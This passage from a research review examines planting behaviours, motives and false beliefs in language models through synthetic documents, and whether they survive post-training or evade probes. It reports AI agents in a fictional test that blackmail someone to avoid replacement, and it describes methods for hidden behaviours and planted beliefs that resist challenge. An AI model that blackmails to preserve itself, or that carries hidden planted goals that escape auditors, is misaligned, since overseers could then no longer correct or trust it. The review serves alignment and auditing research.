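| Tice and colleagues, midtraining against continued pretraining | Yes | No, about 50 times denser in continued pretraining | Continued pretraining, though the difference for misaligned documents nearly vanished after post-training |
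| Tice and colleagues, throughout against midtraining only | No, eleven times as much throughout | Yes | Midtraining in base models; throughout for aligned documents after post-training |

When the amount of text was equal, inserting it later worked at least as well for behaviour as for facts. The results seem to conflict mainly because, in some comparisons, the model that got the content early also saw more of it. That extra text could explain much of the advantage of starting early.

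Recency cannot easily explain every result. In Tice and colleagues' study, the throughout and midtraining-only models read the same amount of synthetic text during midtraining, so recency was equal, but the throughout model had already read another 5 billion synthetic tokens. If the effects of the documents only added up, the extra misaligned documents should have made the throughout model more misaligned. Instead, its misalignment rate was lower than the midtraining-only model's, by 16 points in the base model and 18 points after post-training. Noise between the two pretraining runs may account for some of this difference, but more likely the early documents changed what the model learned from later text.

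Such an interaction is more plausible for behaviour than for an invented fact. Once the insertions stop, almost nothing in the corpus mentions a fictional Martian government, so later training mostly weakens the memory. By contrast, ordinary web text often describes AI systems, and post-training consists largely of examples of how an assistant should respond. A model that already associates AI with a certain character may learn something different from both. Repeated exposure could also matter less for behaviour once the model has learned the general pattern. In Tice and colleagues' runs, the base models usually reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining, well before they had been trained on all the documents.

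The studies also measured outcomes at different points. Wei and colleagues tested base models immediately after pretraining, which favours recent content. The advantage of early insertion for behaviour appeared after post-training, which can undo recent changes. Tice and colleagues' results give mixed evidence that early insertion makes behaviour more stable. For models trained on aligned documents, post-training raised the misalignment rate by 4 points when the documents had appeared throughout, compared with 18 points for midtraining only and 14 for continued pretraining. For models trained on misaligned documents, post-training lowered the rate by 24, 23 and 28 points respectively, so the model with early exposure changed about as much as the others.

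A cleaner test would apply *Hubble*'s design to behaviour. Researchers would insert the same documents, the same number of times, in either the first or last quarter of pretraining, then give every model identical post-training. They would need several runs of each schedule, because Tice and colleagues sometimes found differences of only one or two points between schedules.

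## Does inserted content survive post-training?

Researchers who insert content during pretraining usually want to examine the finished assistant, but post-training changes the weights again and may erase the content. If it does, a detection method that finds nothing is correct, and researchers would be wrong to count that result as a miss.

Inserted content can survive post-training in two senses. It is present if the model can still produce it when asked, for example by stating a rule or choosing the correct version of a fact. It is expressed if the model acts on it in a task that does not mention it. A test of an invented fact may require only presence, but researchers who plant a motive or flaw usually need expression too. Several experiments from 2026 show that a model can keep one and lose the other.

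### A charter that the model knows but stops following

In the fictional world of Baines and colleagues, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it has the necessary skill and specialty and has completed fewer than three runs that week. The clerk gives the run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. The charter's rules don't involve price. A rival set of documents describes clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

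The researchers trained base models on one set of documents, mixed one to one with ordinary text, or on ordinary text alone as a control. Every model then received the same short instruction tuning and final fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, all the examples were ambiguous because the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. The researchers then tested the models on assignments where the two differed.

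The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of charter or profit documents. The table gives the percentage of test assignments in which the model chose the charter's crew.

| Final fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Ordinary text only | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% | 0% |
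| 2% favour the charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When all 8,192 examples were ambiguous, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, 53 percentage points more than the control. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%, only 8 points above the control, which also fell. Training on more of the documents barely helped. A model trained on 1 billion tokens of them scored 89% with only ambiguous examples and 17% with the profit-favouring ones included.

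So few examples probably matter so much because the charter and the profit rule give the same answer on the other 98%. A model that always picks the cheapest crew gets all 8,192 examples right, whereas one that follows the charter gets 164 wrong, so training favours the profit rule.

The same thing happened in smaller models. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the charter 75% of the time after ambiguous examples, compared with 43% for its control, but only 5% of the time after conflicting ones. The documents never affected the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model. Most conditions had a single training run, so small differences are unreliable. But the drop after conflicting examples is large and appears at all three model sizes where the documents had worked.

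The model's knowledge of the charter hardly changed. Baines and colleagues gave the 90% model and the 13% model a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew. They also asked both models how they would choose a crew, and whether a business should follow its fairness policy or take a cheaper supplier. The two models scored nearly the same, even on the questions about preferring rules to profit. An auditor who only talked to the models could not have told which one followed the charter.

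The researchers also varied how much more the charter's crew cost. After the ambiguous examples, the charter-trained models kept choosing that crew as its price rose, but after the conflicting examples they chose it much less often at higher prices. How strongly a model expresses a motive in a test therefore depends partly on how much it must give up to act on that motive.

### Rules that later training never demonstrates

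Post-training can demonstrate only a small part of what a long set of documents describes. To see what happens to the rest, Baines and colleagues wrote fine-tuning examples in which only five of the seven clauses ever decided the outcome. All of these examples favoured the charter.

The charter-trained models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, but so did the controls, which had never seen the charter documents. On the other two, the charter-trained GLM model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for its control. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents had some effect, but not enough to assume that the finished model would follow a given clause.

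Even this effect came partly from worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced the two clauses' worked examples with general descriptions, the improvement over the control shrank in both models. In a separate experiment on a 12-billion-parameter model, removing the worked examples of every clause reduced charter-following after ambiguous fine-tuning from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. Researchers who want a planted rule to affect behaviour should include documents that show someone applying it.

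A second invented subject, "Python 4", gave a less expected result. In this fictional version of Python, every line ends with two semicolons and the word "and" must be in capitals. The researchers trained base models on documents about it, then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its rules and did not require four others. The table shows how often the models applied the other four when a problem required them.

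| Model | Tokens about Python 4 | Before fine-tuning on programs | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

Use of the four demonstrated rules rose to between 83% and 91%. The models may have learned to write programs like the examples, which contained none of the other four features. Whatever the reason, later training can suppress inserted content without contradicting it, by covering the same subject and leaving that content out.

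### When reinforcement learning replaces examples

Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason at length for their reinforcement learning tests, so they used grafting, which adds the weight change learned from the documents to a finished assistant. Their results therefore show how subsequent reinforcement learning affects the inserted content, but not how a full post-training run would affect it.

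They first fine-tuned the grafted model on ambiguous examples in the usual way. In their full results, it chose the charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control (the paper's main text reports a larger improvement, 34%). When they trained it on the ambiguous assignments by reinforcement learning, without letting it reason first, the difference was only 8 points and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. The comparison is slightly uneven because the charter model had trained on 190 million tokens and the control on 50 million.

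Before any training on assignments, the charter model picked the cheapest crew in 32% of the test cases and the charter's crew in 26%. Both habits earn the same reward on ambiguous tasks, so the reward did not favor replacing the more common one. This may explain why the planted motive gained so little, though it is a guess.

With reasoning on, the charter model showed a moderate preference for the charter before reinforcement learning and a slightly weaker one after 256 steps. Its written reasoning often included charter phrases that appeared only in the documents, sometimes word for word. The model even used this content to narrow down the options, but it often still chose the cheapest crew.

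Reinforcement learning does not always suppress undemonstrated rules. One grafted 31-billion-parameter model used almost none of the rules at the start of training on Python 4 problems. During training, its use of the undemonstrated rules rose to about 20%, and its use of the demonstrated ones rose above 70%.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

The dispatch models went through much less post-training than a commercial assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a longer post-training pipeline, on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers used the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which the AI behaves well, another trained on the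 same number in which it behaves badly, and a third skipped this stage. The researchers didn't mix ordinary text into either set of documents.

All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly in science and programming.

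The three models scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions drawn from the scenarios the documents were based on. The gaps between the models were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' original results, and even smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety.

The seven chat tests resembled the documents less. One used real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw deceptive replies. The model trained on good behaviour and the one trained on bad behaviour scored similarly on five of the seven. The good-behaviour model did better on a blackmail test, and the bad-behaviour model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, such as impossible programming problems that encourage cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

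On the chat tests, the models trained on either set of documents scored as well as or better than the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. With only the good documents and the untouched baseline, the researchers could have wrongly credited any gain to the good behaviour in the documents. A testbed for planted behaviour also needs a control model trained on documents about the same subject with the opposite content.

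The experiment does not show that the model forgot the documents. The multiple-choice results suggest that it retained something from them, and the researchers did not test how well it could recall their contents. They note that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that content inserted earlier in pretraining might last better.

### A constitution measured at three stages

*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for how an AI should behave. According to Nutter and colleagues, who later examined the released models, Cho and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 1 billion tokens, half from constitutional documents and half from ordinary text. They trained a control model only on ordinary text.

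The main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI agent is about to be replaced and can blackmail someone to prevent it. The first row of the table comes from Cho and colleagues' own evaluation. The other two come from Nutter and colleagues, who tested each released model 400 times.

| Stage | Blackmail rate with constitutional documents | Blackmail rate of the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
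| Before supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points |

The finished assistant resorted to blackmail in about a third of the tests, even though the documents had appeared to eliminate it in tests of the midtrained model.

The differences in the last column are less discouraging than the middle columns, because blackmail also became more common in the control. Post-training raised it with or without the documents. With 400 tests per model, the standard error of each of the last two differences is about 3.4 points, so the gap after supervised fine-tuning could be chance, but the gap after reinforcement learning is too large for that. Some of the documents' effect survived, although with one model per condition we cannot say how much the gap would vary between training runs.

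The change from the first row to the second is less certain because two teams made the measurements. But Nutter and colleagues have evidence that post-training eroded the effect. They added the weight change from training on the documents to the control model at two stages of its post-training. The model then blackmailed in only 1.2% of tests when the change was added after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.2% when it was added after reinforcement learning.

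### Experiments in which the effect lasted

Anthropic's researchers got better results with documents about Claude's constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a large set of constitutional documents and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models trained on the documents as plain text and then on a small set of general chat transcripts. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user.

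To test whether the effect would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on the constitutional documents, and then each had a different second stage: general fine-tuning, training on good examples of harmless behaviour, or training on good answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage over the first throughout reinforcement learning.

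Kutasov and colleagues found that the experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, and they take this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the text. However, these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately. In the dispatch experiment, which held the documents fixed and changed the later training, behaviour changed but knowledge did not. A good recall score is therefore weak evidence that a model still acts on a text after another stage of training.

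Kutasov and colleagues found signs of the same separation in their models. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of facts from the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values. The models also answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Documents can teach a model about a named character without making the model behave as that character, so researchers who use documents to instill a trait should test both forms of the question.

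*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) combines training on documents that explain a set of principles with fine-tuning on answers that apply them. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results. In scenarios that tempt a model into murder or data theft, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misbehaved 67% of the time without either kind of training. Fine-tuning alone reduced the rate to 48%, and adding the documents reduced it to 3%. In a Qwen3 model of the same size, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 51% to 14%, and adding the documents reduced it only to 11%.

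The documents also gave some protection against conflicting examples. When Baines and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5 model with 2% of the fine-tuning answers reversed, it misbehaved 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. But with 20% reversed, the model trained on documents was back at 67%. The Qwen3 model returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were reversed.

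These results may not be evidence about early insertion. The retests used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and "Instruct" in a model's name normally means that it has already been post-trained. If the documents were added to that model, they came after its original post-training and had to survive only the fine-tuning that Li and colleagues added.

A separate question is whether the documents change what a model learns from later fine-tuning or just add an effect of their own. To find out, Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment in which documents link a liking for cream cheese to a broader value, either affordability or support for America. Fine-tuning then teaches the liking alone. If T is how strongly the model shows the broader value, the interaction is

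[T(documents, fine-tuning) − T(no documents, fine-tuning)] − [T(documents, no fine-tuning) − T(no documents, no fine-tuning)]

A positive interaction means that the documents had a larger effect when the fine-tuning followed them. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. No model showed a strong effect for both values. The interaction seems to be real, but researchers cannot assume that it will appear in any particular model.

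### Which conditions differ

The studies used different models, documents and tests, and none changed only one of these. The next table shows the differences that seem most likely to matter.

| Experiment | Later training | Test | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, Baines and colleagues | Neutral examples, sometimes with 2% in conflict | New assignments of the same kind | Yes with neutral examples, barely with conflict |
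| OpenAI | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Questions like the documents, then realistic chats and agent tasks | Only near the documents |
| Cho and colleagues | General supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Blackmail scenario | Partly |
| Li and colleagues | Answers that apply the same principles | Murder and data theft scenarios | Yes, but less as conflicting answers increased |
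| Kutasov and colleagues | General or supportive fine-tuning, then rewards for harmlessness | Blackmail and similar scenarios | Yes |

The effect lasted best where later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. This could also explain why 2% of conflicting data did much more damage in the dispatch experiment than in the Qwen models. The remaining 98% of the Qwen data supported the documents' principles, while the rest of the dispatch data was neutral. Another possible explanation is the type of document. Kutasov and colleagues used text that explains a character's reasons, and OpenAI used scenarios about whether a fictional AI does the right thing.

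Planted flaws are less likely than invented facts to survive ordinary post-training, because it rewards honesty and harmlessness but rarely touches on the invented facts. Nutter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on documents about an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. Belief in the documents' invented entities survived almost completely. After post-training, the model gave them about a 95% probability of being real, compared with 53% for a control. The behaviour was still visible but much less pronounced, scoring 46 out of 100 against 29 for the control.

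Later training can erase a behaviour even when the training is unrelated to it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further fine-tuned models from *Model Spec Midtraining*, using supervised training on harmless, unrelated data. This could remove the trained behaviour while leaving general ability intact. The behaviour survived better in models that had trained on the documents than in models that had only been fine-tuned on examples, which gives some support for inserting documents before fine-tuning.

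The order of the data also mattered. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers had lowered the Qwen3 model's score on a difficult science test, and de la Fuente and Conmy tried to reverse this by also training the model on its own answers to general questions. Adding these after the behaviour training restored the score but eroded the behaviour, while mixing them in from the start preserved most of both.

### Checking presence and expression after each stage

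Evidence that content is in a model applies only to the checkpoint researchers tested. For a testbed, they should keep a checkpoint from every stage and give the twin without the inserted documents the same post-training. They can then compare the two models at each stage, both on direct questions about the content and on the planted behaviour. In the dispatch experiment, the control model followed the charter 98% of the time when every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, so the charter-trained model's behaviour alone would have been no evidence that its documents had any effect.

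Tests of behaviour need situations in which the planted content and the model's ordinary habits lead to different actions, including some that look nothing like the planted documents. It also helps to vary how much the model must give up to act on the planted content, since a motive that persists when the sacrifice is small may disappear when it is larger.

The two results determine what a detection method should find. The GLM model that knew the charter followed it 13% of the time. An interpretability tool is therefore correct if it finds the charter's rules in the model's activations, and a behavioural audit is correct if it reports a preference for cheap crews. A tool is wrong if it reports that the model obeys the rules because it stores them. If the answer key records only that the researchers trained the model on charter documents, it will mark the audit as a failure and the false report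 of obedience as a success.

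## How can one tell whether an inserted fact is stored like an ordinary one?

A model can answer questions about a planted fact and still store it differently from the facts it learned from ordinary text. "Natural storage" is too vague to measure directly, but researchers can break it into four tests, each of which a planted fact can fail:

- The model can use the fact to answer new kinds of questions.
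- The model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it.
- The model's activations represent the fact as they represent other true statements.
- Nothing in the activations or the replies gives away when or how the model learned the fact.

Each test needs a reference score from ordinary facts. A model that gives up 30% of its ordinary facts under pressure passes if it also gives up 30% of its planted facts. The tests cover only the fact itself, not side effects such as reality drift or less coherent preferences.

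### Memorised but not usable

The first test comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had read the biographies of this second half but had never seen questions about them.

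When each person had one biography, with the details always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, did no better. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from varying the text.

| Text used in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half's questions |
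|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five reworded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies, each in a different order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, plus questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted simple classifiers to their activations at several points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common one. At the word just before the employer's name, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding details together rather than from the person's name alone. With five varied and reordered biographies per person, classifiers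 could predict all six details almost perfectly before the text had given any of them.

A second probe used only the person's name as input, and its accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on the questions. A usable fact about a person should therefore be readable from the activations at the name, which gives a way to test usability inside the model. The varied biographies are the best available reference for ordinary facts, because the web describes well-known people in many different wordings and orders.

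Mixing questions into pretraining also made single biographies usable, as the last row of the table shows. But these runs had four questions for every biography, far more than ordinary text has. The models first learned the answers from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test. Researchers who want a planted fact to resemble an ordinary one should therefore add few questions, if any.

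Varied biographies of other people can also make a fact usable. When the researchers added such biographies for another 100,000 people, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about that group had not changed. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia instead did not have this effect. A fact that appears in only one form may therefore need the training data to include similar facts that appear in many forms.

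In later research, Zucchet and colleagues, who adapted the same biographies, also report that a model needs enough variation in the text to gain usable knowledge. The best evidence from a large model comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's ability to apply the claim in other tasks.

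### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely a planted claim behaves like a fact from pretraining. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared three methods:

- SDF, with 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages
- a system prompt that presents the claim as true, chosen as the most effective of 20
- AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights of a layer to link a subject with a new object, such as cake baking with 450°F.

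The claims differed in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others were false versions of earlier events. Subtle claims contained technical errors, such as the idea that Roman concrete absorbs methane. Egregious claims, such as that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, contradicted basic knowledge.

The researchers measured generality with tasks that depend on the claim without asking about it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. SDF and prompting both did well except on the egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short statements. Each claim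 came with a detailed story that the researchers had to cut into single sentences.

To measure robustness, the researchers told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had been given in a prompt, but it kept most of those inserted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and sometimes cited invented evidence to defend them. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a Qwen3 model trained the same way, even when the instructions encouraged it to look for contradictions.

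Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on a claim to pretend the claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to examine its reasoning. SDF models held up better, so they were probably not just pretending in this simple sense. However, the test can't rule out that training taught them to keep up a role under pressure.

As in Wang, Griffin and colleagues' experiments, egregious claims such as the inverse cube law of gravity were the hardest to implant. The probability that the untouched model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions helped predict which claims would take hold, explaining about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Researchers can measure this probability with little compute before they generate any documents.

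The same check helps avoid overstating the effect of training. The untouched model already favoured many of the false claims about recent events, because the real events were surprising and the false claims were that they had not happened. Training on the documents may therefore contribute little to a high score on such a claim.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, ran a similar challenge on Qwen3 8B. They trained it on documents about many claims, with each document's claim placed before it in a special tag, so that the model would treat any new claim in the tag as true. After two rebuttals, the trained model still asserted the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained by SDF on a single claim were even more robust.

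These comparisons show how much the training added, but not how often the model would give up an ordinary fact. To measure that, researchers would have to argue just as hard against true facts that the model learned in pretraining. Some models readily agree with whoever is correcting them, and would give up true facts too.

### Comparing the activations with those of true statements

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about which category a real thing belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company. For ordinary facts, such a probe usually labels the true version as true and the false version as false. After SDF, it usually labelled the inserted false claim as true and the true version as false, except when the inserted claim was egregious. But prompting had the same effect, even though the model abandoned prompted claims when challenged.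 Passing a standard probe is therefore weak evidence that an inserted fact is stored like an ordinary one.

They also devised a stricter test, an adversarial probe, which looks for any single direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted topics. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe classified the unplanted topics accurately, which gives the baseline for ordinary facts, and identified most planted falsehoods as false. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so by this test those claims looked the same as ordinary knowledge.

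Without the planted true claims, a probe could succeed by recognising anything learned from synthetic documents, whether true or false. When the researchers left them out, the probe caught more of the claims about earlier events, and only two of the five still passed to a substantial degree. SDF had therefore left a trace of how the model learned the claims, separate from whether it treated them as true.

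Part of this mark probably came from how the synthetic documents were written. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe activations as combinations of a few recurring features, to break the probe's direction into more interpretable components. Some components responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal or conventional something was. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than web text does, and when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often stated the planted claim. Researchers can remove this clue by editing the documents, whether they insert them during pretraining or after it.

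A detectable difference does not mean the model disbelieves the claim. The adversarial test may also exaggerate the difference, because Slocum and colleagues left out the ordinary web pages in this experiment to save compute. It would be useful to also test a common misconception that the model picked up from the web, to see how the probe classifies a false belief that was learned naturally.

Sutradhar and Roger tried a different readout, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words they make more likely. Just after the model read a claim, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count for Qwen3 8B.

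| Model and claim | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| SDF model, the false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model, false claims it did not train on | 0.324 |

On this measure, a planted falsehood was almost identical to an ordinary true fact. Part of the drop in the last row may be a general effect of the training, since the SDF models also flagged unrelated false claims less strongly than the original model did.

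The readout also predicted robustness poorly. In the model trained to accept tagged claims, it had almost no correlation (0.03) with which claims survived two rebuttals. The correlation was clearer after further reinforcement learning (−0.37), with claims that had more falsity words surviving less often. A planted fact can evidently pass one test and fail another, so a single combined score would hide useful information.

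### Traces of when the model learned the fact

Even a fact that the model uses, maintains when challenged and represents as true could be distinguishable by when the model learned it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this in *Fresh in memory* by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B in six consecutive stages. The data were questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a random string so that the model could not connect anyone to its pretraining data. Each stage covered different people and repeated its data five times.

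They then asked the model what each string meant and recorded its activations. When they averaged the activations for each stage and projected the six averages onto a suitable plane, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Separate runs with different names gave roughly parallel lines.

The researchers also trained linear probes to distinguish between people in the first stage and people in the last. They tested each probe on people left out of its training, so it could not succeed by memorising names.

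| Training before the test | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Six separate stages, random strings as names | Over 90% |
| Six separate stages, more natural names and sentences | About 80% |
| Six separate stages, then 30 passes over all the data mixed together | About 63% with random strings, 60% with natural names |
| All the data mixed together from the start | 50% |

The last row gives the baseline for ordinary facts. If a model learns two groups of facts over the same period and sees them equally often, a probe can tell which group a fact belongs to no better than chance.

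The line seems to track mainly how recently the model saw the data. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an earlier stage at the end, that stage's average moved to the most recent position. Names that the model had never seen were at the opposite end. The amount of training also mattered, since training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five moved its average further towards the recent end. Differences in activation size or the model's confidence explained only a small part of the effect. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and, with an accuracy of about 85%, in Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA.

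Content inserted last is therefore likely to carry a mark unrelated to its subject. If researchers plant a flaw in a finished model and train no further, the names and ideas in the documents will fall at the recent end of the line. A probe that separates them from older knowledge may be detecting only when they were learned. This is another reason the true claims planted by Slocum and colleagues are a useful comparison, since they were as recent as the false ones.

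Earlier insertion should weaken the signal but might not remove it. Some of the signal survived the 30 mixed passes, even though nothing in them favored retaining the training order. Every person also kept appearing in those passes, whereas a fictional fact inserted early in pretraining would usually never appear again. Because ordinary facts keep recurring, the fictional one might stand out as unusually old. Spreading the documents across the whole run would come closer to the mixed-from-the-start condition, in which the probe failed.

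The signal's value for detection depends on how rare the planted content is. Suppose that 1% of the names in a test come from planted documents and that a probe classifies 90% of each kind of name correctly. Out of 10,000 names, it would flag 90 of the 100 planted ones and 990 of the others, so only about 8% of the flagged names would be planted. Recency could narrow a search, but it could not identify a planted fact on its own.

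The model can also learn to use the signal. After fine-tuning on examples from a two-stage run, it correctly reported the training stage for about 80% of names outside those examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no evidence that models use this information without such training. A model that did might detect that it had learned several of its beliefs at the same time and treat them as less reliable.

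### Tests that still need a pretraining run

Of these experiments, only the biography studies inserted the facts from the start of training, and their models trained on little or nothing else. Slocum and colleagues inserted every claim into a finished assistant, as Sutradhar and Roger did in their main experiments, so their results on robustness and internal representation describe insertion after pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also started from a pretrained model and list training from scratch as an open question. *Layer of Truth* comes closer to pretraining by studying how repeated falsehoods affect a model's internal representations during continued pretraining.

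With open training data, researchers could test all four properties by comparing the planted facts with properly matched real ones. They could choose real facts that appear in the corpus about as often as the planted ones and whose last appearance they can date, then put both sets through the same questions, challenges and probes. The challenges would have to wait until after post-training, but researchers could run the probes at every checkpoint.

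## Is content inserted before post-training stored more naturally than content added after it?

The most direct evidence suggests that content inserted before post-training is stored more naturally in at least one respect. The model comes to believe what the inserted documents describe with much less damage to its other beliefs. Nutter and colleagues compared inserting documents before and after post-training, using the same documents and base model, but they tested only one planted behaviour, and their models differed in more than the order of training.

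The comparison is mainly about side effects, which tests of belief depth do not measure.

### Reality drift

Synthetic documents usually mention invented companies, products or people. A model trained on them should treat those inventions as real, because the documents present them as real, but it should not treat other inventions that way. Reality drift occurs when a model stops distinguishing real things from unreal ones that have nothing to do with the documents.

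To measure it, Nutter and colleagues chose 50 real entities (such as penicillin), 49 famous fictional ones (such as Narnia) and 47 made-up names that no web search could find (such as Orrenhaus Labs). They asked the model whether an entity e was real or fictional, began its reply with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two endings:

b(e) = p(real) / [p(real) + p(fictional)]

They averaged this score over seven wordings of the question and three system prompts, after adjusting for the length of the endings. The separation is then

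S = (average b for real entities) − (average b for unreal entities)

and reality drift is the separation before training minus the separation after it.

The finished Qwen3-14B assistant gave real entities an average score of 92.9% and made-up ones 5.5%, a separation of 87.4 points. After the researchers trained copies of it on documents about four different hidden behaviours, real entities averaged 90.3% and made-up ones 58.9%. The separation fell to 31.4 points, a drift of 56 points. These models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

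The two endings often had a very small share of the total probability, so the ratio between them could be misleading. As a check on a subset of the entities, the researchers had the models write their own replies and another model judge them. The post-hoc models asserted that made-up names were real in 58% of the replies that took a position, close to the 60% from the ratio. For famous fiction, the figure was 30%, compared with 53% from the ratio. The drift on made-up names is therefore well supported, but the ratio overstates the drift on famous fiction.

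Linear probes showed the same loss of separation between real and made-up entities in the Qwen models' activations, but here it came mostly from the real entities, which fell from 76% to 60% on the probe's scale. Made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. The training seems to have blurred the distinction inside the model more than it made invented names look real.

### Preference decisiveness

The second measure is how strongly a model prefers some things to others. Nutter and colleagues had each model make 12,500 choices between pairs drawn from 500 items. They then fitted a utility μ to every item, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

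P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preference decisiveness is the average distance from a coin toss over all pairs:

D = average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee with probability 0.6 and coffee to water with probability 0.8. The formula implies it prefers tea to water with probability 0.86. The three distances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.73, so its decisiveness is 0.51, or 51 on the researchers' 0 to 100 scale. A model that always chose at random would score 0.

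Giving a model a concern for animals can legitimately change what it prefers, but there is no obvious reason why it should weaken all the model's other preferences. In Qwen3-14B, post-hoc training on the four behaviours cut decisiveness from 65.3 to 33.4. The estimated rate of circular preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, also rose, from 11.6% to 18.0%. At least part of the drop in decisiveness therefore seems to be real inconsistency, though consistent indifference, which is not incoherent, could also lower the score.

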